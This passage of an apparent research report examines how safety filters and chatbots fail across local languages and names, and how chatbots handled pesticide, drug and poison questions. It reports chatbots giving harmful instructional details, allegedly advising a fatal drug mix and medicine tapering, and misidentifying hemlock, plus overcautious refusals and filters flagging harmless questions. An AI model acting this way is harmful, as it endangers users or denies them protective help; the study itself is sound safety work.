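A filter most clearly shows weak language ability when it recognises a harmful message in one language but misses its translation. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, built a test called RabakBench from 1,341 messages in Singlish, an everyday form of English in Singapore that mixes in Malay, Tamil and Hokkien, a Chinese language. They used a language model to translate every message into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and ran 13 filters on all four versions. These are the F1 scores for four of the filters.

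| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

WildGuard matched Qwen3Guard on the Singlish messages but detected almost nothing in the Tamil versions. A lack of knowledge about Singapore is very unlikely to explain the drop, because the messages had the same content in both languages. Translation errors may explain some of it, but they would have affected Qwen3Guard too.

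The high scores are less impressive than they look. In RabakBench 76.6% of the messages are unsafe, so a filter that flagged every message would have a precision of 0.766 and a recall of 1:

F1 = 2 × 0.766 × 1 / (0.766 + 1) = 0.87

None of the 13 filters averaged higher than this. Chua and colleagues produced about a fifth of the messages by searching for ones that five existing filters, including AWS Bedrock, misjudged. This makes Bedrock's scores look worse than they would on ordinary messages.

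Safety filters show a similar decline in African languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from questions written by 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers. One question is about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for how an assistant should answer in the country the question came from. Two other models then wrote conversations in which the assistant followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate put the rules and conversations into the local languages. The filter had to detect whether the assistant had broken a rule.

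Abdullahi and colleagues tested 15 models, including guard models and general ones. The F1 scores below are for four guard models and one general model, DeepSeek 3.1.

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
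| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Error rates varied widely by language. When both the rules and the conversations were in the local language, a selection of the models misjudged 24% of the Swahili conversations, 32% of the Zulu, 42% of the Luganda and 44% of the Nyanja. When the rules were in English, the error rate was 19% for Swahili and 41% for Ewe, a language of Ghana. The Luganda and Nyanja figures are rough because they are based on only 74 and 39 conversations.

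Some of these errors may come from the translation. Native speakers checked samples in only four languages, with one person reading 20 items in each. Abdullahi and colleagues removed translations that an automatic check rated poor, and they dropped Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, because nearly all of its translations failed. This was reasonable, but the test therefore leaves out a language that machines handle especially badly. Safety filters may well do worse in Tumbuka than in any of the ten remaining languages.

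Weak language ability also affects the assistants themselves. In Pluralis, the smallest of the three main models gave answers that the judge marked unsafe for 18% of the Bangladeshi prompts in English and 62% of the same prompts in Bengali. For the largest model, the figures were 5% and 18%. But that model did slightly better on the Singaporean prompts in Tamil than in English.

### Missing local knowledge

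A model can understand every word of a question and still not know that the thing in the picture is dangerous. Parrish and colleagues also measured whether answers were badly ungrammatical and whether they were inaccurate, for instance because the model misread the picture or got a local fact wrong. These measures help to separate problems with language from gaps in knowledge.

| Country of the prompts | Ungrammatical, English | Inaccurate, English | Ungrammatical, local languages | Inaccurate, local languages |
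|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 23.6% | 29.0% | 43.9% |
| Singapore | 0.7% | 21.4% | 20.4% | 36.9% |
| South Korea | 1.7% | 35.4% | 18.2% | 43.2% |
| Pakistan | 0% | 20.5% | 28.6% | 40.3% |
| Bangladesh | 0% | 22.5% | 21.7% | 36.1% |
| Taiwan | 0% | 26.8% | 0.6% | 26.3% |

The models wrote almost flawless English, but between a fifth and a third of their English answers were inaccurate, so poor English cannot explain those errors. The results from Taiwan support this, because the models wrote Chinese about as well as English and inaccuracies were equally common in both. In the other five countries, inaccuracies were 8 to 20 percentage points more common in the local languages than in English. Weak language ability therefore added errors, but many would have remained without it.

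The comparison is imperfect because an automated rater produced these figures, and its judgements of factual accuracy matched those of people in 71% to 90% of the cases checked, depending on the country and language. Some of the errors may also be failures of image recognition, where a model has information about camphor but fails to identify it in a photograph. A matched-name test in each language would avoid that problem because it uses no pictures.

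A word's meaning can vary from place to place, even within one language. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives the example of *xífù*, a Chinese word that usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions. A filter may recognise only one of these meanings even if its maker lists Chinese as a supported language. Similarly, a filter could miss a local name for a poison if it recognises only the harmless meaning the word has in a neighbouring country.

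Filters also raise false alarms when they lack local knowledge. Chua and colleagues describe a common Singlish exaggeration that expresses frustration but literally describes suicide. Singaporean annotators recognised it as a figure of speech, but most of the filters flagged it as serious self-harm.

### Safety categories drawn up elsewhere

A filter may interpret a message correctly, identify the substance and still let a dangerous reply through because its categories do not cover the danger. Qwen3Guard, for example, has no category for accidental poisoning.

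Pluralis has nearly the same gap, even though local teams wrote its prompts. The judge used eight safety categories adapted from a general list by MLCommons, an industry and research group that makes AI tests. They cover suicide and self-harm, sexual content, three kinds of crime, weapons of mass destruction, hate speech, and "other", which is for threats and grossly inappropriate content. An innocent question about eating camphor fits none of them. A second list, for answers that offend against local culture, does include local health hazards, alongside etiquette and stereotypes.

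The general definition of an unsafe answer mentions physical danger, so the judge could still have marked the camphor replies as unsafe. But a judge that checks the eight categories one by one might find no match and mark them as safe. This may be one reason the judge missed so many violations, although Parrish and colleagues did not test it.

Borrowed categories can also be too strict. When Chu and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode on Taiwanese messages, 18 of its 21 false alarms involved politics. One of these messages asked the assistant to write a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Chu and colleagues regard this as ordinary political discussion in Taiwan, though it would be sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking places. Qwen3Guard evidently recognised the message as political, so the false alarm was probably not caused by poor processing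 of Chinese or a lack of information about Taiwan.

Some newer guard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025), read their rules from the prompt instead of having them fixed in training. In principle, a health ministry could give such a model a rule about unlabelled pesticides without retraining it. The UbuntuGuard results are fairly encouraging, since the 20B version of gpt-oss-safeguard was the best guard model in the test. Like most of the stronger models, it did better with English rules than with translated ones, so the ministry might get better results by writing its rule in English even if the conversations are in Zulu.

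However, the test was easier than real use. Each conversation came with a handful of rules written for that question, whereas a working filter must apply one set of rules to every subject. A rule about pesticides is also useless if the model does not recognise that the message is about a pesticide.

### Filters trained for one place

Another approach is to train a filter on messages from the place where people will use it. Chu and colleagues did this for Taiwan by further training Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard model, on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts from a chatbot and a popular discussion board. An automatic check flagged possibly unsafe prompts, and at least two people labelled each flagged prompt.

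They then compared the result, TWGuard, with the original on 665 other prompts from the same collection.

| Filter | Unsafe prompts missed (of 133) | False alarms (of 532) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58 | 14 | 0.676 |
| TWGuard | 8 | 1 | 0.965 |

Both kinds of error fell, which a change in sensitivity alone could not have caused. This fits Sabadin and colleagues' argument that a filter must learn to distinguish harmful from harmless speech in each language.

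About 69% of the prompts that Llama Guard missed used a form of question popular on Taiwanese forums. These questions look like idle curiosity but often contain an insult or a hateful suggestion. Llama Guard also missed a vulgar Taiwanese Hokkien word that people write with Chinese characters chosen for their sound. The usual meanings of those characters don't reveal what the word means. A filter could miss a Hokkien name for a household poison for the same reason, though judging by its examples, the test included no such names.

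Local training does not always require much data. A version of TWGuard trained on only 1,078 prompts had an F1 score of 0.956, almost as high as the full version's, but it raised about nine times as many false alarms. A small language community could realistically produce a thousand labelled prompts.

The scores probably overstate how well TWGuard would work elsewhere, because the training and test prompts come from the same two sources and share their slang and style. Chu and colleagues had no separate Taiwanese test. On ToxicChat, the standard set of test prompts, the F1 score rose from 0.538 to 0.645, so the local training had not made the filter worse at general moderation. A more serious limit for poisons is that Chu and colleagues trained and tested TWGuard only on users' messages, so the study does not show that it would catch a falsely reassuring reply.

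*IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that checks messages and replies in English and ten South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. The team trained the filter from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They used Google Translate to put an existing safety dataset into these languages, with about 25,000 training examples in each.

IndicGuard's average F1 score was 0.880 for users' messages and 0.885 for replies. It scored only about 0.01 higher in English than in the other languages, and it beat CultureGuard, an earlier multilingual filter, by about 0.056. On culture-specific harms, its average fell to 0.852 for messages and 0.825 for replies. In six languages it was not trained on, its overall score for messages ranged from 0.753 in Konkani to 0.839 in Nepali.

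The small gap between English and the other languages is weaker evidence than it seems. The test sentences were translations from the same collection as the training data, so they lacked the spelling, slang and mixed languages of real messages. TWGuard, by contrast, was trained mostly on real messages, but only on data from one place.

Bramhecha and colleagues also report that IndicGuard does not over-flag at all. They ran it on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which some sound dangerous but are safe and others are truly unsafe. By their figures, IndicGuard flagged none of the safe prompts and caught 58.57% of the unsafe ones, with an overall accuracy of 58.67%. These numbers fit together only if 449 of the prompts counted as unsafe and just one as safe:

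Unsafe prompts caught: 263 / 449 = 58.57%

All prompts judged correctly: (263 + 1) / 450 = 58.67%

The standard XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so the labels probably got mixed up, and the rate of zero false alarms seems to rest on a single prompt. If the team used the standard set, IndicGuard flagged 263 prompts when only 200 were unsafe, so at least 63 of the safe prompts, about a quarter, were flagged wrongly. Bramhecha and colleagues give treating weeds on a farm as an example of a safe subject that sounds dangerous. A filter that can't tell the difference could block a farmer's question about weedkiller.

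## What does a missed product name mean when the person may be suicidal?

Most people who ask an assistant about weedkiller have weeds. A few are thinking of suicide, and some of them give no other sign of it. If the assistant doesn't recognise the product's name, it sees an ordinary question about shopping, cleaning or farming. Most of the evidence on this problem concerns pesticides. (Anyone who is thinking of suicide, or is worried about someone else, can call a local crisis line or the emergency number. Anyone who may have swallowed a poison needs emergency help at once, even if they feel well.)

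### Why estimates of the deaths differ

Estimates of pesticide suicides usually range from about 110,000 to 300,000 a year. *The global distribution of fatal pesticide self-poisoning* (Gunnell, Eddleston and colleagues, 2007) took the share of suicides that involved pesticides in countries with usable studies and applied it to the WHO's suicide totals for similar countries nearby. *The global burden of fatal self-poisoning with pesticides 2006-15* (Mew, Padmanathan and colleagues, 2017) used a similar method with newer data from 108 countries.

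| Review | Period | Deaths a year, official Indian figures | Deaths a year, corrected for India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunnell and colleagues | Studies from 1990 to 2007 | 258,234 | 371,594 |
| Mew and colleagues | 2010 to 2014 | about 110,000 | 168,000 |

The figures differ mainly because deaths fell between the two periods. About four-fifths of the drop in the uncorrected totals comes from the poorer countries of the WHO's Western Pacific region, which includes China. Mew and colleagues attribute the decline largely to an overall fall in suicide in China. Knipe, Gunnell and Eddleston (2017), in *Preventing deaths from pesticide self-poisoning*, date the figure of 300,000 to the late 1990s and early 2000s and say that deaths have since fallen by more than half. The 300,000 figure is therefore out of date.

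Poor records explain much of the remaining uncertainty. *How many people die by suicide each year?*, an analysis of 71 countries, estimates that under-reporting averages 11.5% in countries with the best records and 34.9% in those with the worst.

The African figures are especially weak. Mew and colleagues had usable data only from Mauritius and South Africa, which have 5.9% of the population of the African countries in their estimate. The older review used local studies from four countries, and the share of suicides involving pesticides ranged from 1% in Durban to 79% in Malawi. Much of the evidence on street pesticides and their local names also comes from Africa, so the number of deaths is especially uncertain in the region where those names may matter most.

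### Short crises and dangerous products

Many people who poison themselves seem to do so in a crisis that soon passes. Rajapakse, Griffiths and Christensen (2013), in *Characteristics of non-fatal self-poisoning in Sri Lanka*, reviewed 23 studies and found that conflict with another person was the most common immediate trigger. Many of the acts appeared to involve little planning. In one of the studies, only 4% of patients who received the usual treatment after an attempt made another within 18 months.

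Other evidence shows that such acts are often serious. *Current situation and influencing factors for suicidal intent* reports that 60.4% of 207 patients who had deliberately taken pesticides were serious about ending their lives. *Eight ‘truths’ about suicide* describes some suicides that happened within minutes of the decision and others that people had planned in secret for a long time. A person can also fully intend to die one evening and be glad to be alive a week later.

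If suicidal crises are often short, keeping the most dangerous products out of reach should save lives. Rubbo, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)*, explain that a person may get through the crisis unharmed or survive a less dangerous act. The total number of suicides should then fall, not just the number involving pesticides.

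Some of the best evidence for this comes from Sri Lanka, where the government phased out three highly toxic pesticides between 2008 and 2011. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* used police records to compare suicide rates in 2011 and 2015.

| Suicides per 100,000 people | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| With pesticides | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| By other means | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| All suicides | 18.3 | 14.3 |

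The small rise in other suicides offset very little of the fall. The researchers estimate that 937 fewer people died by suicide with pesticides in 2015 than earlier trends predicted (plausible range 574 to 1,389). *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites an estimate that the country's suicide rate has fallen by 70% since 1995, mainly through pesticide regulation, saving 93,000 lives.

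The benefit depends on which products a government restricts. Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024), in *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, studied 79,780 patients at ten hospitals. After bans on three highly toxic pesticides, the share of pesticide patients who died fell by 67%. The government later restricted four much less toxic pesticides for reasons unrelated to poisoning. That share then roughly doubled, though it stayed well below its original level. Some people may have replaced the restricted products with more toxic ones.

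Studies elsewhere in Asia have mostly had similar results. All nine that Rubbo and colleagues reviewed found fewer pesticide suicides after bans, and the six that allowed for earlier trends found falls of 28% to 60.5%. Only one of the nine had a low risk of bias in every respect, and other changes can lower suicide rates. In China's more urban areas, for example, pesticide suicides were already falling before the bans. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of reviews, describes a review in which 19 of 23 studies found a fall, usually without a rise in suicide by other means.

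This evidence is about access to products, so applying it to an assistant's answers is an inference. An assistant cannot physically restrict access to a product, but someone may consult it during the few hours when the danger is greatest. Its reply could encourage them to move away from the product and contact someone who can help, or it could give them information that increases the danger.

### When the product is the only clue

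An assistant can't rely on people to say they are in danger. Before they acted, 72.0% of the 207 pesticide patients had not told or contacted anyone who might have helped. Some people might tell a chatbot what they would not tell a relative, but others would ask only about the product.

Suppose someone writes, "There's some moonsalt left from last year. Is it OK to keep it?" Moonsalt is the invented street pesticide from earlier. The writer could be a householder who once had rats, a parent tidying a cupboard or a person in crisis. An assistant that mistakes moonsalt for a bath product will give advice about damp and expiry dates. A guard model with a category for suicide has nothing to flag, because no word in the message suggests suicide.

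Even if the assistant recognises the pesticide, it still cannot tell whether the person writing is suicidal or asking about an accident. *Child and adolescent mortality associated with pesticide toxicity in Cape Town* covers 54 deaths, of which investigators had provisionally recorded 18 as suicides and 13 as accidents. Many of the rest were still under investigation. Most of the suicides were among teenagers aged 15 or over, and most of the accidents were among children aged one to four. A household that keeps a street pesticide may have both a toddler and a teenager.

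Recognising the name still helps, because the assistant can then give a reply that is safe for all three people. It can say that moonsalt is a dangerous pesticide, that nobody should keep it in the home unlabelled, and that a poison centre can advise on what to do with it. It can also say where to find help if anyone has swallowed some or is thinking of harming themselves, which the householder doesn't need but can read in a few seconds.

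### How models answered people in crisis

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, whose study came up earlier, provide the most detailed evidence here. They combined 12 public collections of mental health messages and drew 2,046 for their main test. GPT-4o mini sorted the messages into "no crisis" or one of six kinds of crisis: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, anxiety crises, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. About 60% of the messages showed no crisis.

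Five models then answered every message three times, with no instructions beyond the message itself. GPT-4o mini scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria written by a team that included psychologists and people with experience of mental illness.

| Model | Average score | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4.94 | 0.26% | at most 1.2% |
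| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.75 | 2.79% | 17.51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.72 | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.55 | 0.47% | 2.88% |

By a rough calculation from the published rates, Grok gave about 171 harmful replies, and about 146 of them answered messages about suicide or self-harm. Those two categories made up only a quarter of the messages, so the averages don't show how concentrated the harmful replies were.

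GPT-4o mini, one of the three models the paper singles out for unsafe replies, gave slightly fewer replies of the worst kind overall than DeepSeek. Its average score was low because many of its replies were mediocre. In particular, 27% of its replies to messages about suicidal thoughts scored in the middle of the scale, often because the model apologised, said it could not help and suggested seeing a professional.

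GPT-4o mini also scored all the models' responses, including its own. Its scores were within one point of two human raters' scores 84% of the time, while the raters were within one point of each other 95% of the time. The large gap between Grok and GPT-5 nano is therefore more trustworthy than the small gaps.

In the finding most relevant to product names, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues report that all five models handled open statements of distress better than indirect requests for information. When a user asked a factual question connected with self-harm without explaining why, the models were more likely to give a neutral, accurate or even instructional answer. In one example, Llama 4 Scout answered a question about overdoses with dangerous details and gave a poison helpline number only at the end. Grok often began with a brief warning and then gave the harmful information.

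These failures occurred even though a model could label the messages as crises. But as in the tests of street names, the researchers had told the labeling model what to look for, while the models that wrote the replies had no such prompt. The researchers give examples of the failures but no separate rate for indirect messages, so it is unclear how common they are.

The overdose question was also in plain English and mentioned overdose openly. A message like the one about moonsalt contains much less for a model to notice, so a model that fails on the plain question is unlikely to do better with the local name.

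Even when models recognised the crisis, their replies commonly gave American helplines, although the researchers ran the tests outside the United States. Someone who knows a pesticide only by its name in a South African township needs a South African number.

### Recognising the risk and ending the conversation

A model can notice signs of suicide risk and still respond in a way that discourages the user from saying more. Judd, Vaz and colleagues at UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, and Sentio University in California tested this in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. They had 43 American therapists and trainees play five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo 2 32B, an open model about as capable as GPT-4o mini.

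Each client revealed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or an earlier stay in a psychiatric hospital, one per message. The therapists put each statement into their own words. They rated 829 replies on whether the model named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, gave a specific contact and invited the client to keep talking.

The model nearly always showed empathy and suggested seeking support, but it gave a specific contact, such as a crisis line, in only 41% of replies and invited the client to continue in 14%. As the client revealed more risk factors, the model became more likely to name the risk but less likely to invite the client to continue. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of that invitation was 0.8% at the seventh message, about a sixth of the chance at the first.

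Judd and colleagues argue that this withdrawal could make people feel dismissed and less willing to seek help. They did not measure its effect on real users, and only one therapist rated each reply. They tested a single model, so the exact rates may not apply to other models. The result suggests that teaching an assistant more poison names would not be enough if it reacts to danger by closing the conversation.

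Neither study tested local product names, and both were in English. Judd and colleagues used statements about the clients' lives and feelings, with no questions about substances. The evidence that local names make suicide risk harder to recognise is therefore indirect, and comes from combining these results with the earlier tests of drug names and slang. All six models across the two studies are older than the leading models of December 2026, and GPT-5 nano's low rate of harmful replies shows that newer ones can do much better.

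### Ordinary questions about the same products

An assistant that treated every pesticide question as a sign of suicide risk would fail far more people than it protected. Euronews' *Pesticides cause 400 million farmer poisoning cases a year, study finds* (2026) reports an estimate of 402 to 433 million acute poisonings a year among farmers and farmworkers, affecting nearly half of the world's farmers. *Worldwide unintentional acute pesticide poisonings* cites earlier research in which most farmworkers with pesticide poisoning did not seek medical attention. An assistant may be the only source of advice some of them consult.

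Suicide accounts for the great majority of deaths from pesticide poisoning, although the great majority of poisonings are accidental. The Cape Town study cites an earlier estimate of 385 million accidental poisonings and about 11,000 accidental deaths a year, or one death in 35,000 cases. Even the lowest estimate of pesticide suicides is ten times the number of accidental deaths.

A worker who feels dizzy after spraying needs to know to stop work, get away from the chemical, wash and call a poison centre. A reply that offers only a suicide helpline delays these steps, and a refusal gives the worker none of this advice. Parents need to know whether a product is dangerous and how to store it safely. The same information can help protect a relative in crisis, since safe storage keeps a pesticide away from teenagers as well as toddlers.

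### Using context to tell the cases apart

Pesticide sellers face a similar problem when a stranger comes to the counter. *Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning* reports that up to 20% of people in South Asia who poison themselves with pesticides buy the product for that purpose. Of these buyers, 72% are drunk, not farmers, or both. The researchers trained 28 Sri Lankan sellers for two hours to recognise and respond to such customers. Three months later, 60% of the sellers said they had refused a sale to a high-risk person, compared with 12% before the training. From what neighbours told them, the sellers also believed they had prevented at least seven attempts. The pilot was small and relied on the sellers' own accounts.

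Being drunk when buying pesticides appeared to be a strong sign of intended self-harm in a comparison of 250 buyers in Sri Lanka, described in *The role of alcohol use in pesticide suicide and self-harm*. Of those who bought pesticides for self-harm, 28% were drunk at the time, compared with 0.5% of the others. Among the drunk buyers, 93.3% had bought them for self-harm.

Like a filter's precision, that last figure depends on the mix of cases, and the study deliberately included many people who had harmed themselves. In an ordinary shop they would be a tiny minority. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 of every 100,000 buyers intend self-harm:

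Drunk buyers who intend self-harm: 100 × 0.28 = 28

Other drunk buyers: 99,900 × 0.005 ≈ 500

Share of drunk buyers who intend self-harm: 28 / 528 ≈ 5%

The same sign would now be wrong about 19 times in 20, and would still miss 72 of the 100 people at risk. A seller might reasonably ask a drunk customer to come back tomorrow, because waiting does a farmer little harm. An assistant's response should likewise depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A weak clue can justify a kind question or an extra line about help, but rarely a refusal to give safety advice.

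If at most a fifth of these people buy the pesticide for the purpose, at least four-fifths get it some other way, and many probably already have it at home. An assistant that looked for warning signs only in questions about buying would miss most of them.

An assistant can't see the person asking, but it can read the rest of the conversation. Mention of a pest, a crop, protective clothing or a child's sticky hands suggests ordinary use or an accident. Earlier messages about hopelessness, or a question about harm to a person with no mention of an accident, suggest a risk of suicide. None of these clues is conclusive, because farmers can be suicidal too, and a frightened parent may ask whether a product could kill someone. The parent needs to know that the product is dangerous and whom to call, but not how much would be fatal. That detail could endanger someone who is suicidal, so the assistant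 can leave it out without first deciding who is asking.

When the clues conflict, the assistant can ask what has happened and whether everyone is safe. Judd and colleagues cite clinical research in which asking people about suicide did not give them the idea and may have reduced suicidal thoughts. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that assistants could, with permission, check a user's earlier conversations for signs that a question is out of character. This might reveal a risk that isn't clear from one message, but people may be less willing to confide in a system that stores what they said when they were most distressed.

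The assistant must also recognise the product to understand these clues. Suppose a man has written several despairing messages and then asks whether the moonsalt in his cupboard is still good. If the assistant thinks moonsalt is a bath salt, it may take the question as a sign that he is starting to look after himself, and encourage him to have a long bath.

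## Have chatbot errors about substances hurt people, and were names the cause?

Several people have been harmed after asking a chatbot about a medicine or a chemical, and the families of two who died are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. None of the cases below was caused by the system failing to recognise a name. In most of them, ChatGPT apparently identified the substance correctly but made an error later, and in one it misread a photograph. Unrecognised names may still have hurt people, but such cases would leave very little evidence.

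For each case, it helps to ask what the user wanted to know, what the system answered, and whether recognising a name would have prevented the harm.

### Bromide in place of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors held him under a psychiatric order. A blood test seemed to show far too much chloride, but bromide can register as chloride on this type of test. With help from a poison centre, the doctors concluded that he had bromism, a poisoning caused by bromide building up in the body. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

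Few doctors see bromism today. In the early twentieth century many common remedies contained bromide, and bromism may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions. US regulators ended the use of bromide in medicines between 1975 and 1989.

As the man improved, he explained that he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him, but could find advice only on eating less sodium. He decided to cut out the chloride instead. After reading in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, he used sodium bromide in place of salt for three months.

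The doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what he asked or what ChatGPT answered. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, and they think the answer he got was probably about other uses of the chemical, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The man could therefore have received such an answer, but the retest cannot prove that he did.

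Better recognition of names would not have helped him, since bromide is the correct chemical name and ChatGPT seems to have used it correctly. The answer was wrong because ChatGPT didn't account for the possibility that he meant to eat the replacement. His wording may have hidden this if he asked about "chloride", as a chemistry student or someone who looks after a swimming pool might, instead of "salt", which suggests food. In that case, the everyday name might have been safer than the chemical one, the reverse of the problem with moonsalt, the invented street pesticide. This is a guess, because his own words are lost.

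Newer chatbots seem to handle the question better. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) put it to four of them in October 2026, and none suggested bromide. He judged their answers good but found omissions that a reader would have trouble noticing. Four chatbots are too few to rule out an occasional error. If chatbots made this mistake one time in five, four separate answers would all avoid it about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Illingworth also describes the question as one about replacing salt, which is probably easier to answer safely than the doctors' question about chloride.

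When Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* covered the case in 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. A healthy man who wants to change his diet may not think those terms apply to him.

### The death of Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. He had probably stopped breathing because he mixed alcohol, kratom (a plant-based supplement) and Xanax (a brand of the anxiety medicine alprazolam), according to toxicology results reported by Gizmodo. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, and stepfather, Angus Scott, sued in a San Francisco court in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) lists the OpenAI Foundation and Sam Altman, OpenAI's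 chief executive, as defendants.

This case has a written record, unlike the bromide case. Turner-Scott gave her son's conversation logs to SFGATE, a San Francisco news site. In November 2023, her son asked ChatGPT how much kratom would have a strong effect, explaining that he wanted to avoid an overdose. ChatGPT refused to give any information about using substances and directed him to a health professional. He replied that in that case he hoped he wouldn't overdose, and closed the page. Over the next 18 months, he grew much closer to the chatbot.

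ChatGPT evidently recognised kratom in that first conversation. It was right not to suggest an amount, but it also withheld information that might have protected him, such as the danger of mixing kratom with other drugs and the signs that someone needs an ambulance.

The account of his last day comes from his parents' lawyers. Tech Justice Law's statement, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, alleges that ChatGPT coached him to combine kratom with Xanax, recommended an amount without his asking, failed to recognise signs that he was dying and never told him to get medical help.

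One of the lawyers says that ChatGPT recommended the combination without even a basic warning that it could be fatal. According to Gizmodo, however, the complaint acknowledges ChatGPT warned that mixing benzodiazepines, the class of drugs that includes Xanax, with drugs such as sedatives or opioids could be dangerous. But it alleges that ChatGPT also described a benefit of adding Xanax. Both accounts can be true if the warning was general and ChatGPT never applied it to the mixture Nelson was taking.

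These allegations are unproven, and the toxicology results do not establish whether ChatGPT's advice caused the death. Alcohol was part of the fatal mixture, but the lawyers do not accuse ChatGPT of recommending it in their statement. A court would have to consider what Nelson told the chatbot about his drinking and what he would have done without its advice.

OpenAI called the death heartbreaking in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*. The company said that Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT it has since updated and withdrawn, that the product is no substitute for medical care, and that the current safeguards guide users to real-world help. The quoted parts do not address whether the advice caused his death.

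In September 2026 Turner-Scott took the matter to the US Congress. According to CINA Radio's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen* (2026), she says the chatbot told her son the mixture was safe, and she is asking who is responsible when a chatbot's advice is dangerously wrong. She has the logs, so she is well placed to know what ChatGPT wrote. But she did not know at the time that her son was using it for drug advice, and she is a party to the lawsuit.

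If the parents' account is right, recognising names would not have saved him. ChatGPT linked the brand name Xanax to the right class of drugs. Kratom acts partly on the same receptors as opioids, so the warning about opioids should have covered this mixture too. ChatGPT seems to have recognised and identified the substances, the first two of the four steps from a word to a safe answer, but failed at the last two, judging the danger and giving a suitable answer.

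The lawsuit concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so the refusal in 2023 came from an earlier model. The change of model, the long history of conversations, or both may explain why ChatGPT later advised him.

### An epilepsy medicine

A second lawsuit concerns a medicine that the user stopped taking. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) describes Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy who sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. According to the newspaper's summary, the chatbot helped her reduce her lamotrigine, an epilepsy medicine, and reassured her about warning signs. Doctors said this was unsafe and could bring on seizures. She died of what doctors call sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her parents are suing OpenAI.

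The claim that ChatGPT's advice caused her death is also an allegation. People with epilepsy sometimes die this way even while taking their medicine, though uncontrolled seizures raise the risk.

Lamotrigine is a generic name, the kind that models handle best, and nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that ChatGPT confused it with another drug. A longer list of dangerous substances would not have helped either, because the danger was taking too little of a useful medicine.

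### Hemlock mistaken for carrots

The hemlock case comes closest to a failure of identification. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT 'Nearly Kills' Woman After Falsely Claiming Poisonous Plant is Safe* relays the account of a YouTuber called Kristi, whose friend photographed a plant growing on her property and asked ChatGPT what it was. ChatGPT said it was carrot tops, citing the feathery leaves, and listed poison hemlock among similar-looking plants. When the friend asked directly whether she was holding hemlock, ChatGPT repeated that the plant was safe.

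ChatGPT's reason was that the picture did not show the hollow, purple-blotched stems typical of hemlock. According to the article, the photograph did show them. Google Lens, an image recognition tool, identified the plant as hemlock at once. The friend then gave ChatGPT the same picture on another device, and this time it warned her that the plant was dangerous.

The article contradicts itself about whether the woman ate the plant. She eats it in the opening, but the details describe a near miss in which she asked Kristi before eating anything. The second version fits the rest of the story better. The account depends on one person's posts, although she published records of the conversation.

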